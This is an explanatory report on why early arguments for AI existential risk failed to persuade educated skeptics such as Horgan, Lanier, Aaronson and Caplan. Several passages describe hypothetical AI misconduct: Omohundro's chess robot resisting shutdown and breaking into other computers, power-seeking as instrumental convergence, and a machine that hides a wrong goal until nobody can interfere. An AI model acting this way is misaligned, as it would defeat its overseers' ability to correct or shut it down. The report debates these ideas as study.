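# Why early AI risk arguments failed to persuade informed lay skeptics

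## The early case for AI risk and the audience it was put to

The early case for AI risk is the argument, made by a small group of writers and researchers from about 2000 to 2022, that machines more intelligent than people could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Its best-known advocates were Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute in California (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. They made the argument before chatbots were widely used, when no existing machine resembled the kind they had in mind. Many educated people from other fields heard it, some at length from Yudkowsky himself, and remained unconvinced. Evidence about their reasons comes from recorded conversations, the doubters' own essays, debates with audience votes,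 and later surveys and experiments.

Different advocates cut the argument into different numbers of steps. Yudkowsky once put it in four; Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used six. Five are enough to show its structure:

1. People could one day build a machine that matches them at nearly all intellectual work.
2. Such a machine could improve itself, or design better successors, quickly enough to leave human ability far behind.
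3. High intelligence does not guarantee good goals.
4. Most goals give a capable agent reason to seek power.
5. An AI with slightly wrong goals could therefore do catastrophic harm before people managed to correct it.

### Where the premises came from

The idea of rapid self-improvement goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Good's passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge used "singularity" for the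 break in history that would follow, and counted human extinction among the possible outcomes.

Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century, and a skeptic in 2010 could see that this date had passed. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge was also frank about what might make the idea fail. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, he reported, most participants put hardware as powerful as a brain ten to forty years away. A few others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the computers of the day might have fallen short by a factor of ten billion, and the singularity might never come. Later advocates compared brains with computers to argue that human ability is unlikely to be the ceiling. Neurons fire at most a few hundred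 times a second, as Carlsmith noted, and a brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, while a computer has none of these limits.

There was a separate dispute about how fast a machine might pass that level. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, described two opposing effects. Each advance in AI makes the next one easier to find, but the easiest advances come first, so later ones are harder. They expected the first effect to be stronger, partly because there might already be enough cheap hardware to run many fast copies of the first capable program.

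The economist Robin Hanson doubted that self-improving AI would take off suddenly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the 2008 blog exchange in which he and Yudkowsky argued about this ("foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff). Hanson used the example of Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Hanson reasoned that if self-improvement feeds on itself, the team should have raced ahead of everyone, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. His explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which come from a large community rather than one group with a head start. Yudkowsky replied that factors such as how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input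 to its own improvement explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. The example supports Hanson, but Engelbart's tools never did the designing by themselves, and Good had in mind a machine that would.

Yudkowsky had insisted on separating intelligence from goals since his earliest long work on the subject, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which treated creating a human-equivalent mind and making it benevolent as separate questions. In a draft chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky (2006) asked readers to picture a map of all possible minds on which every human being fits inside one tiny circle. People predict other people by imagining themselves in their place, which works inside the circle but isn't justified outside it. He also described an error that optimists and pessimists share. They reason that because a superintelligence, meaning a machine far better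 than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. This reasoning doesn't establish that the machine would have a motive to bake them.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave this idea its standard name, the orthogonality thesis. According to the thesis, a system of almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. A brilliant planner might, for example, devote itself to counting grains of sand. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Because this definition does not include moral insight, a reader who believes that a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them can still accept the thesis.

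The words "in principle" matter just as much. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the thesis to a much wider readership, and *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) stressed that its defence rests on what designers *could* build. Carlsmith made the same point, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, when he said that intelligence and good goals might be separable in theory but still go together strongly in practice. The thesis therefore means that we can't infer that a machine is kind from the fact that it is very smart, but it doesn't estimate how likely a real machine is to have bad goals.

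The claim about power comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a machine with harmless goals can still be harmful. In a ten-minute conference talk that year, he explained why using a chess-playing robot whose only goal is to win games. If someone switches the robot off, it wins no more games, so it has reason to prevent that. More computing power would help it win, so it has reason to break into other machines. Nobody programmed either behaviour; both follow from the robot's goal and its ability to plan. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) told his audience that the robot would act like a human sociopath obsessed with chess. Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain intermediate aims, such as survival and resources, because these help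 with a very wide range of final goals.

One such aim, keeping its current goal, explains why advocates did not expect to repair a bad goal afterwards. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because at present he does not want anyone to die. By the same logic, a machine with a wrong goal has reason to keep it, and to behave well until it is strong enough that nobody can interfere. They dismissed the robot rebellion of the films as science fiction and worried instead about a superintelligence that was indifferent to people and might have another use for the energy and materials they need to live. Carlsmith contrasted this danger with ordinary industrial disasters such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it.

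### Why a chain of premises invites doubt

Any listener who knows a little probability can work out how likely the five premises are to all be true. If she gives each an 80% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. To reach even odds on the conclusion, she has to be about 87% sure of each premise.

Some listeners judged the argument by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. In 2016 Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of four steps he denied. One reader of Caplan's answer gave each step a 50% chance, multiplied them to get about 6%, and concluded that people probably had nothing to worry about. Many people would still worry about a 6% chance of losing the world. Carlsmith, who found the case disturbing, used the same method. He gave a 65% chance that powerful planning AI becomes feasible by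 2070, 80% that there are strong incentives to build it, and 40% that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, each assuming the earlier premises hold. Together these come to about 21%. Three more premises brought his estimate to roughly 5%, which he raised to more than 10% a year later.

Yudkowsky, one of the advocates, replied in a 2016 post that multiplying estimates for a series of stages can make an outcome look too unlikely. He called this the Multiple-Stage Fallacy and took his example from politics. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver had listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, given him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump had cleared four by the time of the post. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

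Part of the trouble in such cases is that the steps depend on one another. The correct rule is to multiply the chance of the first premise by the chance of each later one *given the earlier ones*. Someone who learned that a machine had matched human researchers would have to revise much of what she believed about AI, including how fast it could improve. If she gives the first premise 80% and each later one 95% once the earlier ones are true, the product is about 65%. She might still have said 80% for every premise if asked about each separately. If all she gives is five separate answers of 80%, the chance that all five premises are true could be anywhere from 0 to 80%, depending on how the premises are related.

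A listed step may also be unnecessary. Carlsmith called his own total a lower bound because an AI could seek power without meeting every condition in his chain. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a forecaster's critique, went further. It argued that breaking the risk into a sequence of things that must all go wrong may itself lower estimates, and that one could instead ask what must all go right for humanity to reach safety. For example, if there are three independent routes to disaster, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one disaster is about 27%.

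None of this makes multiplying probabilities a mistake. The programmer Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate for the success of cryonics Yudkowsky had called an egregious example, replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he would like to see how the method performs in practice before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time. Listing many routes to an outcome can also inflate its estimated risk, just as listing many hurdles can shrink it. A listener can use the arithmetic to work out how much confidence each step needs, but not to justify that confidence. For most of the early period, there was little evidence to justify it. Yudkowsky had conceded in 2006 that AI risk came with no actuarial statistics and no well-confirmed model.

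### Who the informed lay skeptics were

In this report, an informed lay skeptic is an educated person outside AI safety research who has heard the early case and doubts it. The group includes science writers, biologists, philosophers, economists, financial traders and superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate prediction, most of whom are not AI specialists.

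In 1998, Hanson made an early attempt to collect informed lay people's reactions. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. The invitees included the physicist Freeman Dyson, the molecular biologist Gunther Stent and the economist Hal Varian, but also AI researchers such as Marvin Minsky, as well as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Hanson left readers to judge whether the discussion had succeeded.

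The science writer John Horgan is closer to an informed lay skeptic. He interviewed Yudkowsky on video in 2008, by his own account not very well. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he gave Yudkowsky as an example of a smart person who believes things Horgan finds preposterous. His other example was a leading geneticist who believes in the resurrection of Jesus.

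Caplan (2016) is more useful because he went through the argument step by step. He agreed that AIs would not be automatically nice, and he accepted instrumental convergence in one word. He rejected rapid gains in ability, because he thought Hanson had won the debate about them, and he rejected the conclusion. He thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since no human group is automatically nice either. He expected some governments to build nasty AIs on purpose, but that frightened him no more than nasty governments already did. One of his readers objected that he had conceded more than he realized, because if most goals lead a capable machine to seek power, dangerous machines are easy to make by accident. The objection is strong against anyone who expects machines to outgrow human control, but Caplan did not expect that, so his position depended mostly on his doubt about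 rapid gains.

Unlike informed lay skeptics, most members of the general public had never heard the premises, so a poll records their response to a phrase or a headline rather than to an argument. AI researchers have technical knowledge and a professional stake that the lay skeptic lacks. Both groups are useful for comparison, but studying them can't show what happens when an intelligent outsider follows the reasoning and rejects it.

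The skeptics on record chose to give an interview, write an essay or join a study, so they are not a random sample of outsiders. Advocates also heard from a skewed sample. Carlsmith admitted that the people he talked to most about AI risk were heavily selected for being worried about it.

### Objections and changes of mind

An objection is common if many doubters give it when asked. "We could just switch it off" is a likely example. The standard reply is Omohundro's chess robot, and a doubter who hears it may drop the objection, keep it, or move to another. An objection is sticky if doubters keep it after hearing the standard reply. Caplan's doubt about speed is sticky, since he knew Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Hanson and still sided with Hanson. An objection is sound if it really weakens the argument, which can't be settled by counting the people who hold it. The familiar complaints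 that brains are not computers, that only evolution produces a will to dominate, or that the whole story is science fiction need examination on all three points. A sound objection can also be rare. One of the better ones came from Carlsmith, who had a background sense that visions of the future like this one usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered.

To test whether an argument persuades people, researchers need a question with a definite answer. They usually ask for a risk estimate, the probability a person gives to an existential catastrophe from AI, often called p(doom). Vague wording defeats this purpose. When Yudkowsky wrote of a "possibility" of rapid gains, Caplan complained that this was true of any scenario and asked for a probability with a time frame. Yudkowsky agreed in a comment that only probabilities matter, but said that nobody had good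 knowledge of the year. He inferred from his own behaviour that his planning horizon was 8 to 40 years.

In a before-and-after measure, researchers ask the same people the same question before and after they hear the argument, so that they don't mistake starting opinions for the argument's effect. Answers can also drift for other reasons, such as people thinking harder the second time or guessing what the researcher hopes to hear. To account for some of this drift, researchers can give a second, randomly chosen group a neutral text as a control. Suppose the average estimate rises from 10% to 16% among people who read the argument and from 10% to 12% among those who read the neutral text. The argument then accounts for about four of the six percentage points.

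Even a clear finding of no persuasive effect would not show that the listeners had made a mistake. They may have weighed the premises and found them weak, heard nothing new, or already held the estimate that the argument supports. A listener who came away from the early case in 2021 thinking there was about a 95% chance that catastrophe would not happen by 2070 would have agreed with Carlsmith.

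## Recorded conversations with scientists and science writers, 2008 to 2010

The website Bloggingheads.tv published filmed conversations between two people, usually about an hour long. Each speaker looked into a computer camera while talking to the other by phone (Zimmer, 2007, *From blogger to blogginghead*). Yudkowsky discussed AI there with the science writer John Horgan in June 2008, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier that autumn, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2009 and the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci in 2010.

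In these conversations Yudkowsky, the main advocate of the early case, answered objections on the spot. The guest then had to accept the answer, repeat himself or move on, whereas a skeptic writing an essay can ignore replies. The conversations can therefore show how an objection comes up and whether it survives a reply, but they can't show how common it is. Even on the site, Yudkowsky had opponents besides these four guests. In *Foxes, Hedgehogs, Science and Knowing*, for instance, another scientist (2009) looked back on a two-part debate with him and argued that poetry and painting also help people understand themselves.

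### Horgan and the confusion with Kurzweil

Horgan already had a firm view of the subject, having written a book about how the human brain defies explanation and replication. In the same week as the conversation, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum had an issue on the singularity, in which he argued that recreating consciousness in a computer was too hard to happen soon, according to *Slipping towards the Singularity* (2008), a post on the community site MetaFilter.

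Viewers' comments record two of the arguments Horgan used against Yudkowsky. He brought up the Fifth Generation project, a Japanese programme of the 1980s that set out to build intelligent computers and fell far short. Yudkowsky replied that the 1980s were a poor guide to the long run. Horgan also said that belief in the singularity looked like an apocalyptic religion. One viewer called Horgan a sloppy thinker but judged that he had won on credibility, and warned Yudkowsky that he would hear the religion charge again and needed an answer to it. Another reader, commenting on Hanson's *Aaronson on Singularity* (2008), thought Yudkowsky had dealt with emotionally motivated pessimism in the same interview.

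Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky again in 2016, this time by email (*John Horgan interviews Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2016). In his introduction for Scientific American, Horgan wrote that their 2008 conversation had gone badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Ray Kurzweil.

Kurzweil is an inventor whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* made the singularity widely known. He extrapolated exponential trends in computing and other technologies to predict that machines would match people by about 2030, and that by about 2045 people would be able to transcend biology, upload their brains to computers and live forever. Horgan's mistake was easy to make because Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both expected machines to surpass people and had both used the word "singularity", and Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute.

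Their arguments were nevertheless very different. When Horgan finally asked about this in 2016, Yudkowsky answered that AI is a software problem, so nobody can predict when it will arrive from Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. He didn't expect the first superhuman intelligence to come from people merging with machines. He pointed out that it took a century after the first cars before anyone could even begin to put a robotic exoskeleton on a horse, and a car would still be faster. He thought the world had changed more between 1930 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2010, which doesn't fit well with a theory of accelerating change. The only threshold he cared about was AI becoming capable of strong self-improvement, and he said nobody had a graph of progress towards it. Above all, he thought it was false to tell people that they were on course for wonderful times. He thought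 a good outcome would take hard work that the people in charge might have no immediate reason to do.

Evidence that exponential trends level off weakens Kurzweil's dates but mostly doesn't affect the early case, because none of its five premises includes a date or a trend line. At most, it gives a skeptic a reason to think that the first premise, that people could build a machine that matches them, will take longer to come true.

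Others shared Horgan's confusion. In *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence* (2008), a blogger recommended the Lanier conversation and explained the topic by reprinting his own column about Kurzweil's predictions. In a discussion of *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, one reader recalled first reading about the singularity in a Wikipedia article full of Kurzweil quotations and exponential graphs. He dismissed the whole group of ideas, although he already believed that AI was achievable and would have a profound effect on the world. This is one person's memory, but it shows how someone could reject the early arguments about AI risk without having heard them.

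Clearing up the confusion didn't persuade Horgan. After Yudkowsky listed his differences from Kurzweil, Horgan asked whether he had a shot at becoming a "superintelligent cyborg" and then at immortality, both of which are Kurzweil's hopes. Yudkowsky said he didn't want to be a cyborg and asked why Horgan was adding that. Horgan then repeated his earlier charge that the singularity is an escapist, pseudoscientific fantasy that distracts people from climate change, war and inequality, and asked why that was wrong.

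Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was trying to forecast facts by psychoanalysing people. Some people will be escapist whether or not a machine can improve itself, so their escapism is very weak evidence about whether one can. He said the outcome depends on how much each improvement helps the AI find more. Suppose an AI improves itself by an amount δ, which makes it clever enough to find further improvements of size k × δ. If k stays above 1 for long enough, the improvements grow into an intelligence explosion. For example, if k is always 1.1, the fiftieth improvement is more than 100 times as large as the first. If k is below 1, the improvements die out. If it is always 0.5, all the later improvements together add only as much as the first.

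He admitted that nobody could observe k directly, but thought there were indirect clues. If people could only push a machine up to their own level, progress in computer chess should have slowed once programs passed the best players, and it did not. Evolution offered another clue. Mutations that bring only tiny benefits tend not to spread through a whole population, so the mutations that made human ancestors cleverer must have continued to bring larger ones. He also told Horgan that his worry would be unnecessary if k were too low, if the methods people develop for controlling weaker AIs kept working on stronger ones, or if every sufficiently advanced mind turned out to be nice.

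The chess example is good evidence against a ceiling at the human level, but weaker evidence about k, because people made most of the improvements and the programs did not redesign themselves. Horgan's charge can also be made without psychoanalysis. People have often predicted that history was about to end and have been wrong so far, so a listener with no way to estimate k might reasonably start from that record. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't address this version. Horgan had the written answers when he introduced the interview, and he still described Yudkowsky as a smart person who believes preposterous things. Of the four guests, he gives the clearest example of a sticky objection.

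### Lanier, Pigliucci and consciousness

Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, had long criticised the culture of AI research. He believed that people who think of computers as potential minds write worse software. In the conversation, he gave the example of Clippy, the animated paperclip that interrupted Microsoft Office users with unwanted advice, and treated it as a pure expression of that culture. The conversation lasted about 85 minutes. According to the topic list in *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence*, it also covered whether people are machines, whether there is any point in trying to explain consciousness, whether anything exists except quarks, and what is wrong with IQ tests.

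Lanier compared AI researchers to religious believers. Yudkowsky took this to mean that he held a false belief, and wanted to know which one. Viewers disagreed about why he never got a clear answer. Many of them, commenting on the blog where Yudkowsky posted, thought Lanier was dodging the question by laughing, changing the topic and appealing to his own experience. A more charitable viewer thought Lanier had no particular false belief in mind. On this reading, Lanier meant that science works well when a single unknown is surrounded by things people already know, but that with too many unknowns at once, even a careful thinker ends up reasoning the way religious people do. Another viewer thought Lanier, who said he had been having this discussion for decades, had decided early on that he and Yudkowsky shared no premises.

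If the charitable reading is right, Lanier objected to the attempt to answer the question rather than to any of the five premises. The objection has some force, since the early advocates had few established facts to reason from. But it doesn't favour the skeptic, because if too little is known to argue that superhuman machines would be dangerous, too little is also known to be confident that they would be safe or that they are far away. Neither man conceded anything, and viewers drew different lessons. One told Yudkowsky that he had lost because his logic was too narrow for Lanier's breadth. Another had found AI enthusiasts off-putting, but became more sympathetic to them when Lanier failed to defend his position. He still wanted an argument about timing. He wrote that it could be ten years or a few thousand, and that he couldn't see how anyone would decide.

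Pigliucci, a philosopher of science who had trained as a biologist, came closer to attacking a premise. According to MIRI's *New Transcript*, the conversation was meant to unpack the assumptions that determine whether a singularity is plausible. Yudkowsky began with three definitions of the word. Since at least 2008, he had been telling people to distinguish three ideas: Kurzweil's accelerating change, Vinge's point beyond which nobody can predict the future, and Good's intelligence explosion.

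They then discussed whether a computer that simulates intelligence is actually intelligent. If it isn't, the first premise is in doubt, because people could build a perfect imitation of a thinker without building a thinker. Yudkowsky replied that a machine that can solve problems over a sufficiently broad range of areas has what we mean by intelligence, so "only simulating" doesn't refer to anything. Pigliucci soon moved from intelligence to consciousness. Some viewers complained that he was confusing doubts about whether a computer could have a human mind with doubts about whether it could be intelligent at all.

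The early case requires only the second kind of ability. Omohundro's chess robot needs only a goal and the ability to plan, whether or not it feels anything. To make consciousness an objection, a skeptic must also claim that a machine without it would be unable to do some of the planning, science or engineering that makes a superintelligence dangerous. The early case fails at its first step if that claim is true, but otherwise an unconscious machine could still take control of the world.

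In Kurzweil's version of the future, by contrast, consciousness is crucial. Someone who uploads her brain to live forever gains nothing if the copy isn't conscious. A guest with Kurzweil in mind therefore had good reason to press the question, which may partly explain why the subject took up so much time. It can't be the whole reason, because Lanier's doubts about explaining consciousness were part of a broader view of people and machines that he would have held even if Kurzweil had never written a book.

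### Missing background

Some of Yudkowsky's replies depended on ideas he had explained elsewhere. One viewer said that as he listened to the Horgan and Lanier conversations, he thought of particular blog posts that answered almost every claim the guests made. In just the six weeks before the Horgan conversation, Yudkowsky had published more than forty posts, most of them about quantum mechanics and how scientists ought to reason. A guest who hadn't read them heard a short answer without the argument that made it persuasive.

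Vocabulary added to the problem. "Friendly AI" sounds like a polite chatbot, but Yudkowsky used it for an AI whose goals are good for humanity. A "seed AI" is a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and rewrites itself until it is more intelligent. Even "intelligence" had a technical meaning, which was skill at reaching goals. A philosopher could spend an hour disputing that choice of words without helping anyone judge whether such a machine was possible or dangerous.

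When the background was missing, Yudkowsky often recommended something to read. In 2008 he directed Aaronson to his draft chapter on AI and global risk, and Aaronson's readers to an essay on the three meanings of "singularity". In 2016, after giving Horgan the argument about k, he said the debate was not simple and pointed to a longer paper. This is sensible with a reader, but someone watching a video learns only that an answer exists. It also makes the guests harder to judge. If Pigliucci heard one sentence of a reply that needs ten pages, his continued disagreement doesn't show that the full reply would have failed.

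One viewer made a similar point in Horgan's defence. He argued that most people start with wrong assumptions about intelligence, and that correcting all of them is a lot of work for a one-hour podcast. A skeptic could fairly answer that anyone with an elaborate theory can make this excuse, even if the theory is bad. An interviewer could test the excuse by finding a guest who already has the background and seeing whether he agrees with the theory.

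### Aaronson, who had the background

Aaronson came close to being that guest. He studied the theoretical limits of computers, had worked as an AI programmer while a student at Cornell, and had been reading the blog where Yudkowsky and Hanson wrote for two years. He had read Yudkowsky's chapter on AI risk "with great interest" and recommended it to others. Consciousness was not an obstacle for him, because he thought the mind-body problem lay outside science.

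Aaronson had set out his position a year earlier in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). The essay replied to Kurzweil, so even the best-informed guest first addressed the subject as Kurzweil had framed it. He agreed with Kurzweil that there is nothing wrong with overcoming nature through technology, and that people would have to recognise the rights of machines that asked for them with originality, humour and wit. He also accepted that superhuman AI was compatible with all known laws of physics, but disagreed about when it would come. If forced to guess, he said, he would expect human-level AI to take many more centuries or even millennia, though an unexpected discovery could change everything.

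Aaronson's reasons came partly from his own field. Computer scientists get used to problems that are easy to state clearly but that nobody knows how to solve. They learn to look for an easier question that someone would have to answer first, and to distrust all estimates of how long the hard one will take. Aaronson's time in AI had also given him a sense of how far the field had to go. He wrote that his work on Cornell's robot football team had taught him plenty about getting robots to pass to each other but very little about what intelligence is.

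Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking ignorance for knowledge. He argued that someone who doesn't know how to build an AI will feel that it is very hard and take that feeling as evidence that it is far away. He claimed that heavier-than-air flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible both a hundred years and five years before they were achieved. Aaronson said he was offering only a probabilistic guess, and he disputed the history. He said physicists in the 1930s had understood fairly quickly that a bomb was feasible but would require turning a whole country into a uranium-enrichment factory. They didn't know, he said, that the United States would enter the war and do it.

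Aaronson then traced the disagreement to Yudkowsky's phrase "AI's key". He didn't think AI had a key, and compared it to cancer or climate change, a problem with a million little keys that open doors with more little keys behind them. The number of missing insights affects how fast AI progresses as well as when it arrives. A small group might find a single missing insight and race ahead of everyone, but if a million are missing, progress is more likely to be gradual and spread over many people, as Hanson had argued. According to a viewer, Aaronson made a related objection in the 2009 conversation, that science doesn't advance through nine people working in a basement.

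Aaronson also doubted that a superhuman machine would be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. Computer scientists have shown that any computer above a fairly low threshold of capability can simulate any other, though some are slower. He suspected that minds might be similar, so that a person could follow a superior machine's thoughts by replaying them in extreme slow motion. This is a thoughtful objection to the claim that people could not understand such a machine, but it gives little reassurance about the machine's power. A mind that thought ten thousand times faster than a person, to use his example, would get through a year of thinking in under an hour.

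By the time Aaronson and Yudkowsky talked on camera, they knew fairly precisely where they disagreed. They mostly discussed the singularity and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, and in *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson apologised in case they had agreed too much. He later recalled saying that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that his "uncertainty was in the exponent", meaning that he didn't know even roughly how many zeros to put in the number of years. For all he knew, it could plausibly take thousands of years. When Yudkowsky reacted with disbelief, Aaronson repeated the claim more firmly. In *On being wrong about AI*, he called it a poor performance and said he had known so at the time.

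This kind of uncertainty can be a good reason to start preparing. Someone who thinks AI is equally likely to take tens, hundreds or thousands of years is giving it a one-in-three chance of arriving within a century. Aaronson was calmer because, although uncertain, his best guess was centuries or more. Yudkowsky couldn't refute that with a date of his own. One viewer thanked him for finally giving some timescales, but called them incredibly vague.

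The two also briefly discussed whether a machine would keep the goals its designers gave it. According to a viewer, Yudkowsky asked why, if designers could give a machine one stable value, it would also acquire values they couldn't control. Aaronson answered that this is how people work. His point matters because if a machine's goals drift as people's do, it might not keep a bad goal as advocates feared. But it might not keep a good one either, and then Yudkowsky's plan to build a reliably benevolent AI would fail too.

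Several people who watched the conversation were put off by Yudkowsky's manner. One complained that he was pushy and condescending about matters that are inherently speculative. Aaronson replied that this had sometimes bothered him too, but that it was no reason to ignore what Yudkowsky was saying. He added that someone who considered the singularity as well established as evolution would naturally sound as exasperated as a biologist talking to a creationist. Another critic's *Existential Risk and Public Relations* argued that some of Yudkowsky's claims about himself made people less likely to work on existential risk than if they had never come across him. This is possible, but the critic had no measurements, and four conversations with the same advocate can't supply them. Testing whether a different speaker would have been more persuasive would have required someone else to make the same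 case to similar listeners.

Aaronson himself was not put off, and he agreed that Yudkowsky's behaviour made sense given his beliefs. He wrote that it would be sensible to be obsessed with the singularity if you thought that it was near and that what people do now has even a fighting chance of affecting it in predictable ways. Aaronson believed neither, and because he expected AI to be centuries away, he didn't see how anyone could know how to prepare for it, or whether preparing would do more harm than good.

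Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Aaronson's 2008 essay, had given the standard reply to the first half of this. He argued that the work has to begin early because nobody can be sure that AI is far away, and people will have no chance to try again if they get the first superhuman machine wrong. Aaronson answered that he understood the argument, but that his question was how much thinking about it so early would help. Nesov replied that nobody knew it was early, and that there wasn't yet even a community of researchers who understood the problem. That reply gives a reason to try but no evidence that trying would work. The five premises don't provide any either, so a listener could accept all of them and still share Aaronson's doubt.

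## Three objections in the skeptics' own writing: brains, evolution and science fiction

Three objections recurred in essays that skeptics published between 2008 and 2017. Some argued that the brain is too complex for engineers to match. Others argued that evolution gives no reason to expect ever-greater intelligence, or intelligence that wants power. Others saw the scenario as science fiction, or as a religion for people who don't believe in God. Several of these writers were answering Kurzweil rather than Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

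### Whether engineers need to understand the brain

Horgan argued from the brain's complexity in *The consciousness conundrum* (2008), written for IEEE Spectrum's singularity issue (the first half is reprinted in a blog post, Integral Options' *IEEE Spectrum*, 2008). He wrote that an adult brain has about 100 billion neurons, each linked to as many as 100,000 others. Singularity enthusiasts assumed a quadrillion connections, each carrying ten signals a second, for a total of ten quadrillion operations a second. They predicted that computers would exceed this speed within about a decade. Horgan accepted the prediction but denied that raw speed would produce a mind, because neuroscientists had no theory of how a brain makes one.

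In an update eight years later, Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, Horgan explained that the missing piece was the neural code, the rules by which electrical signals in the brain become perceptions, memories and intentions. Neuroscientists had several candidates for it but no agreement. The brain might carry information in how often a neuron fires, for example, or in the exact timing of each signal. If 1 stands for a signal and 0 for a pause, 010101 and 100011 mean the same thing under a code that counts signals, but different things under a code that depends on timing. The biologist Steven Rose told Horgan that even a perfect recording of his own brain as he watched a red bus would not reveal what he felt, because his reaction depended on his whole history, including a time in childhood when a bus nearly ran him over.

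The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, attacked Kurzweil's estimate that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate a brain. Kurzweil had reasoned that the design of the brain is in the human genome, which holds about 800 million bytes of information. He compressed this to 50 million bytes, assigned half of it to the brain, and arrived at a million lines. Myers answered that the genome holds a set of molecular tools rather than a design, and that the brain takes shape as a few hundred billion cells use those tools in response to one another and to their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids, which Kurzweil's arithmetic would reduce to about 12 bytes. Biologists could not have worked out what RHEB does from its sequence alone, so they had to alter one protein at a time and measure what happened to the others.

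Kurzweil replied that he had mentioned the genome only to show that the brain is simpler than people think, not as a method for copying it. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, compared this to counting the transistors in a processor and announcing how little information it takes to create all the software that runs on it. He also complained that Kurzweil had never measured how much people already knew about the brain, so "exponential" progress had no starting point. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) argued that Kurzweil was roughly right about technology as a whole, but that nobody could apply the general trend to a single hard problem such as the brain.

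These are strong arguments against uploading people into computers. An upload has to reproduce one particular brain and its history, and Rose's bus gives an idea of how much that would involve. They also count against one route to AI that Bostrom considered, in which the first machine with human-level intelligence is a simulation of someone's brain. But the early case for AI risk requires only a machine that can do what people do, and engineers have often matched nature without copying it. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, himself a skeptic about superhuman AI, gave the usual example in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). Inventors inspired by flapping wings ended up bolting propellers to fixed wings, a way of flying that no animal uses.

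The complexity of the brain was still a reasonable ground for doubt in 2008, because the brain was the only working example of general intelligence and nobody had another design. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, admitted to Horgan that computers were idiot savants. The most powerful ones couldn't tell cats from dogs unless someone painstakingly programmed them to. Only nine years later, the AI researcher François Chollet gave sorting images into 10,000 categories as an example of how *narrow* AI still was.

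By 2026, AI systems could converse on most subjects, write working software and prove new theorems. Engineers had built them by training large networks on data, although nobody had solved the neural code. People evidently don't need to understand the brain to reproduce much of what it does, which settles one part of the dispute. It remains unclear whether the same methods will produce a machine that matches people at everything, and the success of these systems has no bearing on uploading.

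Myers's forecast shows that an obstacle to copying the brain need not be an obstacle to AI. He correctly predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to type an unknown protein sequence into a computer and get a complete description of its functions. He had also called predicting a protein's folded shape an essential first step in Kurzweil's plan. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold, an AI system built without simulating a brain, largely solved that problem.

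### Whether minds can go far beyond the human level

A skeptic can accept all of this and still doubt that machines will become much more intelligent than people. Chollet, who created the popular deep learning software library Keras, lists his 2017 essay on his website as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) quotes long passages from it under the stronger title "The impossibility of intelligence explosion".

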